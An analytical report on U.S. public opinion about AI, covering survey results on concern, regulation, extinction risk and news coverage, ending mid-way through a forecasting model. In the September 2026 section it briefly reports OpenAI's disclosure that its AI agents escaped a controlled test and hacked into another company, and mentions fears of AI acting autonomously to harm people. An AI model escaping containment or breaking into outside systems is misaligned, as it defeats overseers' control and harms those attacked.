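A common claim is that people fear AI because it is unfamiliar, and will worry less once they use it. Comparisons between users and non-users give this some support. Palm and colleagues found that people who had used a tool such as ChatGPT were somewhat less concerned and much more supportive of further development. Annenberg's survey of June and July 2026 makes a finer comparison between people who had not used AI in the past month, light users (up to "a few times") and heavy users (at least "many times"). The table gives percentages of each group.

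| Answer | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the U.S. will be negative | 54 | 40 | 29 |
| Negative for education and skills | 49 | 42 | 31 |
| Negative for employment and jobs | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| Negative for privacy and data security | 68 | 69 | 69 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 64 | 60 | 60 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71 | 70 | 63 |

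Heavy users have a much better opinion of AI in general and of its effect on education, but they are as pessimistic about jobs and privacy as people who never use it. If using AI does make people less worried, the effect seems limited to their general impression and to things they have seen AI do well.

Even the difference in general outlook may not come from using AI, because people who dislike AI tend to avoid it. In Pew's February survey, 60% of those who did not use chatbots gave lack of interest as a major reason, and 54% gave concern about their personal information. Annenberg's two surveys may reflect the same pattern. Between early 2026 and that summer, the share of non-users grew from 16% to 21%, and non-users as a group became more negative, while light and heavy users became less negative. This could happen without anyone changing their mind if some critics stopped using AI.

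Trends over time are a harder test of the claim that familiarity with AI reduces concern, and they don't support it. In Pew's surveys, chatbot use grew from 33% of adults in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026, although Pew changed the question slightly. Concern barely changed, from 51% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. In Gallup's Bentley survey, the share of people who called themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, and the share who saw more harm than good also rose. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), also found that self-rated knowledge grew, while trust in AI stayed low and optimism about its effect on jobs and the economy declined.

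The claim that familiarity with AI reduces worry fits young adults worst. Two-thirds of those under 30 use chatbots, the highest share of any age group, and 61% have heard a lot about AI, yet their worry has also grown the most. Familiarity might still reduce a given person's worry a little, with bad news about AI outweighing the effect. But these surveys give no reason to expect national concern to fade as more people use AI.

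### How the public compares with AI experts

People who work on AI are the most familiar with it, and they are far more optimistic about it than the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew surveys of 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public.

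Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares the views of experts and the public by subject. The gap was widest on work, where 73% of experts but only 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. The figures were 69% and 21% for the economy, and 84% and 44% for medical care. Experts were less likely than the public to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (39% against 64%), but twice as many experts expected fewer jobs as expected more. Only 11% of experts and 9% of the public thought AI would be good for elections.

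Pew defined experts as people in the United States whose work related to AI and who had written for or presented at AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. They know how the systems work, but most such people are not specialists in labor markets or elections, and they chose to work in AI and often earn a living from it. Their optimism therefore does not prove that the public is misinformed. Both the experts and the public wanted more personal control over AI and worried more about too little government regulation than too much.

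### Support for regulation and slower development

In Annenberg's 2026 surveys, 65% and later 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% said it had done too much. In the summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said it had done too little. Pew also found in February 2026 that 63% thought AI development was moving too fast and 2% thought it was moving too slowly. Labow reports that in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults that September, 64% said too fast and 8% said too slowly. Because the two polls used different panels, the close match between 63% and 64% makes it unlikely that either figure is a fluke.

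In a 2025 Gallup and SCSP survey, 80% of respondents wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. But 79% of the same respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

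The wording of Gallup's question may have raised the 80% figure. "Maintain" suggests keeping existing rules, which sounds safer than adding new ones, and the question combined AI safety with data security, which is popular in its own right. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind. The question also presented slower development as a downside, but most Americans already think AI is moving too fast and would see slower development as a benefit.

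Support for regulating AI looks weaker when people can easily say they don't know. In a 2025 survey across all 50 states by the Civic Health and Institutions Project, 41% said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% said it would go too far, and about a third were unsure, according to Stanford HAI. When Annenberg asked whether Washington or the states should take the lead on regulation, 33% had no answer, which suggests that many people who want AI regulated have not thought about how.

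About two-thirds of the public want more regulation, while about 1% name technology as the top national problem, partly because the questions ask for different things. Respondents can agree that the government should do more without committing to anything, but naming a top problem means putting AI ahead of every other issue. In the summer of 2026, 21% of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to have a *very* negative impact on the country. Even if everyone who named technology in Gallup's poll that September shared this expectation, only about one in twenty people who held it would have named technology as the top problem.

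Many people also expect the harms to affect other people. Far more Americans see a high risk to society than to themselves, and most workers do not fear that technology will make their jobs obsolete.

Broad agreement may limit political debate about AI. In the Gallup and SCSP survey, 97% said AI safety and security should be subject to some rules, so a candidate gains little by supporting them. Voters also have no obvious party to turn to. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job.

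Opinions about a concrete local project can change much faster. Between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026, opposition to new data centers in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%. Over the same four months, the share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error.

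## Survey answers on extinction and catastrophe

In 2023 polls of Americans about AI as a threat to humanity, results ranged from the 4% who chose AI from a short list as the most likely cause of human extinction to the 76% who said they were at least somewhat concerned about AI as a threat to the human race. Most of this gap comes from differences between the questions.

Two documents prompted many of the polls. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing some large AI systems. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published what became known as the extinction statement. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to *Views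 on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Kestin and Soares used the same sentence to survey the audience of a Harvard book talk.

### The main polls from 2023 to 2025

Monmouth University Poll (2023) interviewed people by telephone in January, before either document appeared. YouGov surveyed its volunteer panel in April, and Ipsos conducted a poll for Reuters in May. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, recruited respondents through the survey website Prolific and used a statistical model to adjust the results to the adult population.

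In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute commissioned a YouGov poll of voters. Its release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, describes the group's mission as showing that the public "has valid concerns about the future of AI". In 2025 the polling company Verasight reported its own survey in *People worry AI could dominate humans*.

*Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024, gives the wording and results of many of the 2023 polls. It includes a poll by the firm Public First and a survey of 1,169 people by the Sentience Institute, part of the institute's repeated AIMS series on AI, morality and sentience. AI Impacts warns that Rethink Priorities may have an agenda and may decide whether to release a survey based on its results.

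The table groups the questions by what they ask.

| Question | Poll | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is it possible?** AI's effects could be "so harmful that it would risk humankind's future" | Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | 4,415 adults | 61% agreed |
| AI could risk the future of humankind | Reuters/Ipsos, Aug 2025 | 4,446 adults | 58% agreed |
| **How likely is it?** AI ends the human race, no date given | YouGov, Apr 2023 | 1,000 citizens | 44% at least somewhat likely |
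| **By when?** AI causes extinction within 10 or 50 years | Rethink Priorities, Apr 2023 | 2,444 adults | 9% and 22% at least moderately likely |
| Percentage chance that AI will "lead to the extinction of humanity by the year 2100" | Rethink Priorities, Jun 2023 | 2,407 adults | Median 15% |
| Chance of extinction from advanced AI in the next hundred years, from six options | Public First, Mar 2023 | 2,052 people | Median 1% |
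| **Are you concerned?** AI machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race" | Monmouth University Poll, Jan 2023 | 805 adults | 55% very or somewhat worried |
| "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | YouGov, Apr 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| "Threat to the existence of the human race" | AI Policy Institute, Jul 2023 | 1,001 voters | 76% at least somewhat concerned |
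| "AI dominating humans" | Verasight, Jul–Aug 2025 | 1,509 adults | 69% at least somewhat concerned |
| **Should it be a priority?** The extinction statement | YouGov, Jun 2023 | 2,000 adults | 55% agreed |
| The extinction statement | Rethink Priorities, Jun 2023 | 2,407 adults | 59% agreed |
| The extinction statement | AI Policy Institute, Jul 2023 | 1,001 voters | 70% agreed |
| **How does it compare?** The single likeliest cause of extinction, with five named | Rethink Priorities, Apr 2023 | 2,444 adults | 4% chose AI |
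| Up to three likeliest causes, with eleven named | YouGov, Aug 2025 | 1,128 citizens | 16% chose robots or AI |

### How far the share moves with the question

Fewer Americans agree with claims about AI risk as the claims become more definite. In 2023, 61% agreed that AI could put humanity's future at risk, and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely to end the human race at some point. Only 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. These figures come from three pollsters with different samples and answer options, so the exact differences between them mean little. But the order is what one would expect from people who were paying attention to the question, because a risk with no deadline includes the distant future, and it is easy to agree that something "could" happen.

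Questions about probability give more precise answers, but those answers depend more on the question's format. Rethink Priorities asked for a percentage and got a median of 15%. Less than three months earlier, Public First had offered six ranges or values and got a median of 1%. The time periods were similar (77 years against 100), so the difference probably comes mostly from the format. Most people don't have a figure in mind for the chance of human extinction, so they take a hint from the options. An answer of 1% looks moderate when it is the third-lowest of six choices, and 15% looks low on a scale from 0 to 100.

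A minority of very high answers raised the mean in the Rethink Priorities survey to 26%, far above the most common answer of around 1%. An estimated 13% of adults would say exactly zero.

Answer options also explain much of the variation in concern. The AI Policy Institute's respondents could say they were "extremely", "very", "somewhat" or "not at all" concerned, with no option between the last two. Monmouth offered one, and 28% chose it, saying they were "not too worried". Counting them as worried would raise Monmouth's figure from 55% to 83%, so the institute's uneven scale alone could account for its 76%. Verasight's scale was uneven in the same way. The top two answers together drew 43% in the AI Policy Institute's poll and 41% in Verasight's.

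The institute's release also describes the 76% as voters who "believe" AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, although the question was about their concern. The release gives the share who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event as 83% in one place and 86% in another. The detailed answers add up to 86%, including 33% who thought such an event only "somewhat" likely.

Most respondents agreed with the extinction statement in all three national polls that used it, but agreement differed by up to 15 points. YouGov did the interviewing for both the lowest result and the highest, so the choice of panel doesn't explain the gap. The institute's poll, which had the highest result, was taken about six weeks later and surveyed voters rather than all adults. Its questionnaire also put brief arguments about AI before many of its policy questions, which may have raised agreement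 if respondents read some of them before the statement.

Rethink Priorities tested one possible source of error by asking people both whether they agreed with the statement and whether they supported it, and got nearly the same results, 59% and 58%. In a 2024 survey cited by Kestin and Soares, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. Age may partly explain the lower figure, since Rethink Priorities found the most disagreement among people aged 18 to 24.

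People can agree with the statement without thinking extinction is likely. Rethink Priorities asked the same people both questions, and a clear majority agreed even though half put the chance at about 15% or less. Those answers are consistent, because even a 1% chance of everyone dying would be a good reason to make prevention a priority. The 59% and the institute's 70% therefore don't measure the share of Americans who expect AI to destroy humanity.

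### What changed when pollsters repeated a question

When Monmouth asked its question in April 2015, 44% were worried about AI threatening humanity's survival. The 11-point rise to 55% in January 2023 is larger than the margin of error for the change, which is around 7 or 8 points, and it came before the pause letter and the extinction statement. The share who were "very worried" grew from 16% to 25%. But the shares expecting AI to do more harm than good (42% and 41%) or to hurt jobs and the economy (72% and 73%) barely changed over the same period.

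The question repeated most often is YouGov's, which asks about concern that AI will end the human race. In April 2023, 46% of respondents were concerned. MarketingProfs reports that this had fallen to 36% in a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults around the end of November 2024. YouGov (2025) then found 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. The ten-point drop after 2023 is too large to be due to chance. The six-point rise in 2025 is close to the most that chance could plausibly explain, since each poll has a margin of error of about 4 points.

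The Reuters/Ipsos figures moved less. In May 2023, 61% saw a risk to humanity, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure, according to Daily Sabah. In August 2025, 58% saw a risk and 20% disagreed, according to GovTech. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that the later poll used a probability-based sample with a margin of error of 1.5 points. Reuters/Ipsos and YouGov both show a fall of about three points from spring 2023 to summer 2025. Reuters/Ipsos took only two readings, so it could not have picked up the dip that YouGov found in between.

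Who is worried can change even when the national figure is steady. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity. By 2026 the shares were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Liberals and conservatives read much the same news about what AI systems can do, so the technology alone is unlikely to explain why concern rose 19 points among liberals but not among conservatives. Distrust of the Trump administration, or of technology executives seen as close to it, may have contributed.

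Polls that report similar national shares can also differ on which age groups are most worried. In Monmouth's telephone poll, concern was highest among people 55 and older, at 61%, and lowest among those under 35, at 46%. Ten weeks later, YouGov's online panel found the reverse: 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those 65 and older. Monmouth's age groups were small, while YouGov's earlier poll of more than 20,000 people also found that older Americans were less concerned.

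### Extinction and voters' priorities in the same poll

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) uses a single poll to compare concern about AI with its salience, whereas most such comparisons use separate polls. The magazine polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Of these, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. The 25% in the headline is the share who thought extinction likely but did not list AI.

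These figures are enough to work out how the two answers overlap:

27% − 25% = 2% thought extinction likely and also listed AI

About 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely put AI among their top two issues (2 of 27 percentage points), compared with about 5% of all other voters (4 of 73). If the two answers were unrelated, 1.6% of all voters would have given both (27% × 6%). The actual share was 2%, which is barely distinguishable from 1.6% given the rounding.

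Voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue. By the same calculation, about two-thirds of the voters who listed AI did not think extinction was likely. They were presumably concerned about other things, such as jobs, children or data centers.

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters who don't see AI's effects in their own lives. Jain compares it to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but it wasn't clear how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling. If the comparison holds, the issue's low priority among voters is weak evidence of how they would react to an actual disaster.

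The poll does not show whether voters were thinking of the next ten years or the next thousand. Voters who expect extinction in the distant future have good reason to vote on rent and health care. If they expect it within a decade and still leave AI out of their top two issues, they either think politicians can't do anything about it or don't hold the belief very firmly.

### Where opinion stood in September 2026

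In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Monmouth asked a similar question with comparable answer choices in January 2023, when 55% were worried, including 25% who were very worried. The comparison is rough because the pollsters differ, but an increase of 18 points overall and 13 points in the strongest answer is hard to attribute to wording.

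Quinnipiac released the poll during an unusually alarming month. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company. It also cites the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a decade at more than 10%. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll the article describes, 69% said they had followed news of major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Majorities in other September polls were also worried about AI. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports one such poll, and most respondents in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Polls taken in an ordinary month might find less worry, as YouGov's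 did in late 2024.

Quinnipiac also asked which danger concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Even if everyone in the 33% was also among the 73% worried about human survival, they would make up less than half of that group. Many of the others may be thinking of governments, criminals or terrorists with powerful tools. Researchers who warn about extinction often mean AI systems that escape human control, so it would be a mistake to count all 73% as sharing that fear.

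### Real fear or easy agreement

One reading of these polls is that Americans have a real and fairly stable fear of what AI could do to humanity. YouGov's two polls of April 2023 are good evidence for this. In the first, respondents had just read a question about the pause letter that quoted its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". After readers criticized this, YouGov ran a second poll. It moved the pause question later, dropped a question about AI overtaking human intelligence, let people say that extinction from AI was impossible, and listed AI with eight other possible causes. Again 46% were concerned, and only 10% said it was impossible. If the first result had been a reaction to alarming language, concern should have fallen in the second poll.

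The second poll also tested whether the wording of the question changed support for the pause. YouGov randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions. Support was 57% with a plain question, 61% when the question quoted the letter's warning, and 60% when it also included a reply from critics. Each version had about 330 respondents, so the test could have missed an effect of several points, but a large effect is unlikely. The fear also does not depend on naming AI. In early 2026, YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned.

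Social pressure doesn't seem to inflate the answers either. Rethink Priorities asked people to guess what percentage of other Americans considered extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely. People who exaggerate their own fears to fit in may still report honestly on others. The median guess was 13%, slightly above the 9% who gave that answer themselves. This suggests that people underreport the belief, if anything, though they may also overestimate how many others hold it.

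The opposing reading is that most of these answers reflect agreement bias more than fear. Results from before ChatGPT fit this view well. In a 2017 Morning Consult poll on the AI Impacts list, 50% agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. When Rethink Priorities asked people in 2023 to choose among threats, 4% picked AI as the likeliest cause of extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. The questions differ a little, since a threat can be great without being the most likely one. Still, it is hard to believe that half the country firmly considered AI the greatest threat in 2017.

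YouGov's second poll also supports the skeptics. Before the poll listed any causes, 43% of respondents were concerned about the human race coming to an end. Once it listed causes, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone worried about extinction by nuclear weapons should be at least as worried about extinction in general, so about a quarter of respondents became concerned only after the poll suggested a cause. The poll also found that 25% were concerned about an alien invasion, which is a useful baseline for how much concern a question can produce by itself. Concern about AI was 21 points higher than that, but lower than concern about nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

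Rankings can exaggerate the difference in the other direction, because they record only each respondent's greatest fear. When YouGov allowed respondents three choices in August 2025, 16% chose robots or AI, four times Rethink Priorities' figure, and 2% chose alien invasion. Respondents evidently distinguish AI from far-fetched threats, and this is clearer from the forced choice than from the ratings.

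In June 2023, 68% told Rethink Priorities that they worried about AI's negative effects in daily life only a little or not at all, and 8% worried a lot or nearly all the time. This fits the skeptics' view that the fear exists mainly in answers to surveys. But Rethink Priorities had no comparable figures for other dangers, and many people who believe nuclear war could end civilization probably don't think about it most days. Low daily worry rules out widespread dread, but people could still sincerely believe in the risk.

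These results suggest that a minority is firmly afraid and a larger group expresses the same fear when asked. Before 2026, the share choosing the strongest answer on a balanced scale was 25% in Monmouth's poll and between 16% and 19% in YouGov's. The wording is least likely to have influenced these respondents. About another quarter of adults were "somewhat" concerned, and their answers could easily change with the next question or a few months of news.

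Open-ended questions come closest to showing what people fear without a prompt. In a May 2023 Fox News poll, 16% of voters gave reactions to AI that the pollster grouped as afraid, scared or dangerous, though they did not necessarily name the danger. In the June 2025 Pew survey described by Kennedy and colleagues, about 10% of all adults rated AI's risks as high and gave as their reason that AI is hard to keep under control. Even if all of them had extinction in mind, that share is less than a quarter of the 43% who told YouGov in the same month that they were concerned about AI ending the human race.

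## News coverage of AI and how it may shape public priorities

Most Americans can't check for themselves whether AI threatens elections, national security or human survival. They learn about these dangers largely from the news, so coverage could affect how much they worry about AI and how high they rank it among the country's problems. The amount of news about AI increased severalfold after ChatGPT's release, yet the share of Americans naming technology as the top problem stayed at or below 1%.

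### The agenda-setting hypothesis

Agenda-setting is the hypothesis that the amount of news coverage an issue gets affects how important the public thinks it is. Coverage may have this effect without changing people's opinions on the issue. McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), tested the hypothesis in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. Interviewers asked 100 registered voters who had not firmly decided how to vote what they were "most concerned about these days", regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, the researchers collected political news from the five newspapers, two magazines and two television networks that supplied nearly all of the town's political information. They sorted the voters' answers and the news into the same categories.

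The issues with the most coverage were also the ones voters mentioned most. The correlation was +.967 for prominent stories and +.979 for minor ones, where +1 is a perfect match. Each correlation seems to rest on only about five data points, because the main issues were foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights. Among individual outlets, the correlation for prominent stories was .96 for the *New York Times*, .63 for CBS and .30 for both *Time* and *Newsweek*.

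A correlation like this could arise because the news influenced voters, because editors covered what their audience already cared about, or because voters and editors responded to the same events. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that their figures did not prove the first explanation, but they thought it the most plausible. The outlets were unlikely to be following the concerns of Chapel Hill voters, since five of the nine were national and none of the others were based there. Against the third explanation, the researchers argued that few people see a campaign except through the news. That argument is weaker for issues people experience directly, such as the war for a voter with a son in Vietnam.

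McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters took in only news about their own side. They looked separately at the 45 respondents who leaned toward a candidate. In 18 of 24 comparisons, these voters' priorities matched the news as a whole more closely than the news about their preferred candidate or party.

Later researchers compared news magazine coverage with answers to Gallup's most important problem question over the 1960s and found a correlation of +.78. A common explanation is that people name whichever news issue comes to mind most easily. Montgomery College's *Agenda Setting Theory*, a textbook chapter, attributes the effect to a very large number of messages about the same issue, not to one or a few striking stories. If that is right, AI would need heavy coverage compared with inflation or immigration before many people named it as the most important problem.

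### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs offered an account of why attention to an issue rises and then falls. According to Downs, in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), many domestic problems pass through five stages:

1. The pre-problem stage. A bad situation exists and alarms some experts or interest groups, but most people pay little attention.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Dramatic events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, make the public suddenly aware of the problem. People are alarmed but also confident that society can solve it fairly quickly.
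3. Realizing the cost. People gradually learn that a solution would take a lot of money and require sacrifices from large groups. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, for example, but millions of people want to keep driving.
4. Gradual decline of interest. Some people get discouraged, some avoid the subject because it feels threatening, and others get bored. By then a newer issue is usually entering the second stage.
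5. The post-problem stage. The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals. Agencies and programs that the government set up at the peak usually survive, and average attention stays higher than it was before the public discovered the problem.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the model on U.S. government organizations and found that organizational activity peaked at the same time as public concern or immediately afterwards. This supports the link between public attention and new institutions.

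Downs thought that issues that go through the cycle usually share three characteristics. The problem hurts a minority, often less than 15% of the population. The arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And the problem is not exciting in itself, or is no longer. AI fits the first two fairly well. In the Wisconsin survey of October 2025, half as many people saw a high risk to themselves as saw a high risk to society, and both AI companies and chatbot users benefit from the technology. But new and sometimes alarming stories about AI keep appearing, so it may hold attention longer than poverty or poor public transportation did.

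The evidence from 2023 fits only part of Downs's second stage. Concern jumped within months, but AI did not become a leading national priority, and the public showed little confidence that government could deal with it. By that standard, AI was still in the pre-problem stage at the end of 2025. The model doesn't specify how long any stage lasts, so it can't be used to predict when or whether AI will leave this one.

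### How much coverage grew

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared coverage from the six months before and after ChatGPT's release on 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, eight of them American. The average number of articles mentioning AI rose from 132 to 842 a month.

That is a little more than a sixfold increase, although the paper's abstract says tenfold. The monthly averages fit the size of the dataset, since six months at each rate gives 5,844 articles and the researchers had 5,846. They found the articles through Google, which may favor recent pages, so even the sixfold figure could be somewhat too high. They also had to leave out paywalled sites, including the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*.

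Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* found that online coverage of ChatGPT did not grow much until January and February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and Google announced a competitor. Around the same time, television stations began to air stories about chatbots almost daily. Within six months ChatGPT was getting about as much coverage as cryptocurrencies did in 2021, when the price of Bitcoin peaked, and far more than virtual reality or deepfakes.

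Much of the television coverage was on business channels, led by CNBC. Among the three big cable news networks, CNN and Fox News covered ChatGPT more than MSNBC. In *OpenAI's ChatGPT Holding Steady On Business TV News Channels*, the GDELT Project, which monitors news worldwide, also found few mentions on mainstream channels. One CNBC program, *Squawk on the Street*, accounted for 11.6% of all mentions of OpenAI and ChatGPT across six channels. People who watch a morning stock market show aren't representative of the public, so total airtime overstates how much AI news most Americans saw.

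OpenAI had largely disappeared from television news by April 2024, according to the GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024). Coverage of AI in general may not have fallen, because stories about Google, deepfakes or job losses might not mention OpenAI. In the specialist press, coverage kept growing for longer. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) draws on 22,230 articles from ten outlets, including *Wired* and *The Verge*, and reports a large increase from 2006 to July 2024.

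None of these counts runs through 2025. The best substitute is what people remember hearing or reading. The share who told Pew they had heard or read a lot about AI grew by 14 percentage points between 2023 and 2025. Heavier coverage could explain that increase, but so could more conversations at work, more personal use, or two more years in which to hear about AI.

### What search data can show

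In the GDELT Project's *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search*, web searches for ChatGPT at first followed nearly the same path as global news coverage. Coverage rose sharply on December 4, 2022, leveled off, and then began a steady climb on January 4, 2023. It also peaked on December 7, but searches did not.

On other subjects, researchers have tested whether news coverage or searches came first. *What We Read, What We Search* (2018), a study of news and searches in 193 countries, cites work by Towers and colleagues showing that American news coverage of Ebola drove searches about the disease. Ebola is well suited to this test because hardly any Americans had a reason to search for it except the news. By contrast, someone who searches for ChatGPT may be worried about it, but is more likely to want to use it for a task such as writing a cover letter.

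Google Trends, the usual source of search data, reports interest relative to the highest point in the period, which is set to 100, rather than the number of searches. Searches for "ChatGPT" were bound to rise sharply after November 2022 because the product did not exist before then. Searches for "AI job losses" or "is AI dangerous" would come closer to measuring concern, though some are made by students writing essays.

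In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) built a broader index from 20 AI-related search terms, covering technical ideas, applications, regulation and generative AI. They compared it with the share of Pew's respondents who had heard a lot about AI and found a correlation of .57. But they had only three points in time to compare, and with so few, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about six times in ten. The comparison therefore provides very little evidence about whether searches track public awareness.

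### What the coverage was about

If most AI news is about new products and share prices, more of it may not make people think of AI as a national problem. A review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and her coauthors, summarized by Nieman Lab, found that before ChatGPT, news organizations had generally evaluated AI positively and treated it as an economic story. Later studies of particular kinds of coverage found similar results. Coverage in the ten technology outlets was positive overall, although both positive and negative sentiment increased after 2022. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and social media posts about language models in health. Their tone was generally positive and became more so between December 2022 and December 2024, and few explained the risks thoroughly.

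In general news, sentences about AI involved danger and risk more often in the six months after ChatGPT's release than before it, and experts and political leaders featured more prominently. Ryazanov and colleagues found this by using software to label the situation each sentence described, such as someone giving a warning. *Disappointment or hype?* reports that coverage in three leading American newspapers concentrated on everyday uses and current effects, and was neither enthusiastic nor apocalyptic. Coverage was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were those developing or selling it.

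Two 2025 papers by the same team examine which dangers the news mentioned. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) searched for English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They obtained the text of 31,252 articles and used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to summarize the harms each one attributed to AI. The model found harms in 12,385 articles, or about 40%. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish news, cites a similar figure from Nguyen's earlier analysis of Western media, in which 47% of AI articles mentioned risks. An article can be positive overall and still mention a harm, so these figures don't contradict the finding of a favorable tone.

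GPT-4o then sorted the harms into seven categories. It scored 0.90 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, when tested on 300 examples that the researchers had sorted by hand. The table shows the percentage of American articles reporting some harm that fell into each of four categories. An article could fall into more than one. The researchers took the outlets' political leanings from the website Media Bias Fact Check.

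| Harm | All U.S. outlets | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.3 | 36.7 | 25.7 |
| Malicious use | 31.1 | 36.2 | 43.1 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 24.9 | 36.1 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 21.6 | 20.8 |

Outlets on the left and right can cover a risk at similar rates but raise opposite complaints about it. In coverage of malicious use, outlets on the right reported that governments could make AI "woke" or use it to suppress conservative opinion, while outlets on the left reported that it could spread extremist content and false claims of voter fraud. In coverage of discrimination, the right reported on Google's Gemini depicting the founding fathers as people of color, and the left reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of color.

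Another 20% of the American articles reported on unsafe or unreliable AI systems. Outlets on the left mostly wrote about systems that don't work well enough, while those on the right wrote more about systems that could escape control or kill everyone. But only 5.8% of the 7,893 American articles, or about 460, came from right-wing outlets, so a few websites could account for much of the difference. The sample also excluded articles behind paywalls, so it may not represent American news as a whole.

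Emphasis also varied by country. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of South African articles but 25.1% of Israeli ones. Australia had the highest share of articles mentioning malicious use, at 38.6%, and the United States had the lowest.

The team's second paper, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), applied a similar method to 42,853 articles from 27 countries and gives a separate figure for existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or loss of control over AI. Of the 16,312 articles that reported a harm, 50.6% mentioned harms to society, such as job losses and political manipulation, and 32.9% mentioned legal harms and violations of rights. Existential risk appeared in 7.2%, and in 6.7% of the North American articles. Articles mentioning existential risk therefore made up less than 3% of all AI articles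 in the sample.

These figures are less reliable than the first paper's. GPT-4o scored only 0.60 when the researchers checked its sorting against their own, so they reported only the six categories in which it identified at least 70% of the relevant cases. The two papers also cover the same period and use some of the same articles, so their agreement that economic and political harms dominate is not independent confirmation.

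Fear of extinction does not seem to follow the amount of coverage closely. Right-wing outlets worldwide mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of articles reporting a harm, compared with 6.8% for left-wing outlets. Yet in YouGov's American polls, concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals between 2023 and 2026 and hardly changed among conservatives. The articles studied run only to October 2024, so a later change in coverage could explain some of this difference.

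### Whether coverage comes before concern

The usual way to test whether coverage leads opinion is to ask if last month's news helps predict this month's concern, once last month's concern is already in the forecast. In its simplest form the forecast is

Cₜ = a + b·Cₜ₋₁ + k·Nₜ₋₁ + eₜ

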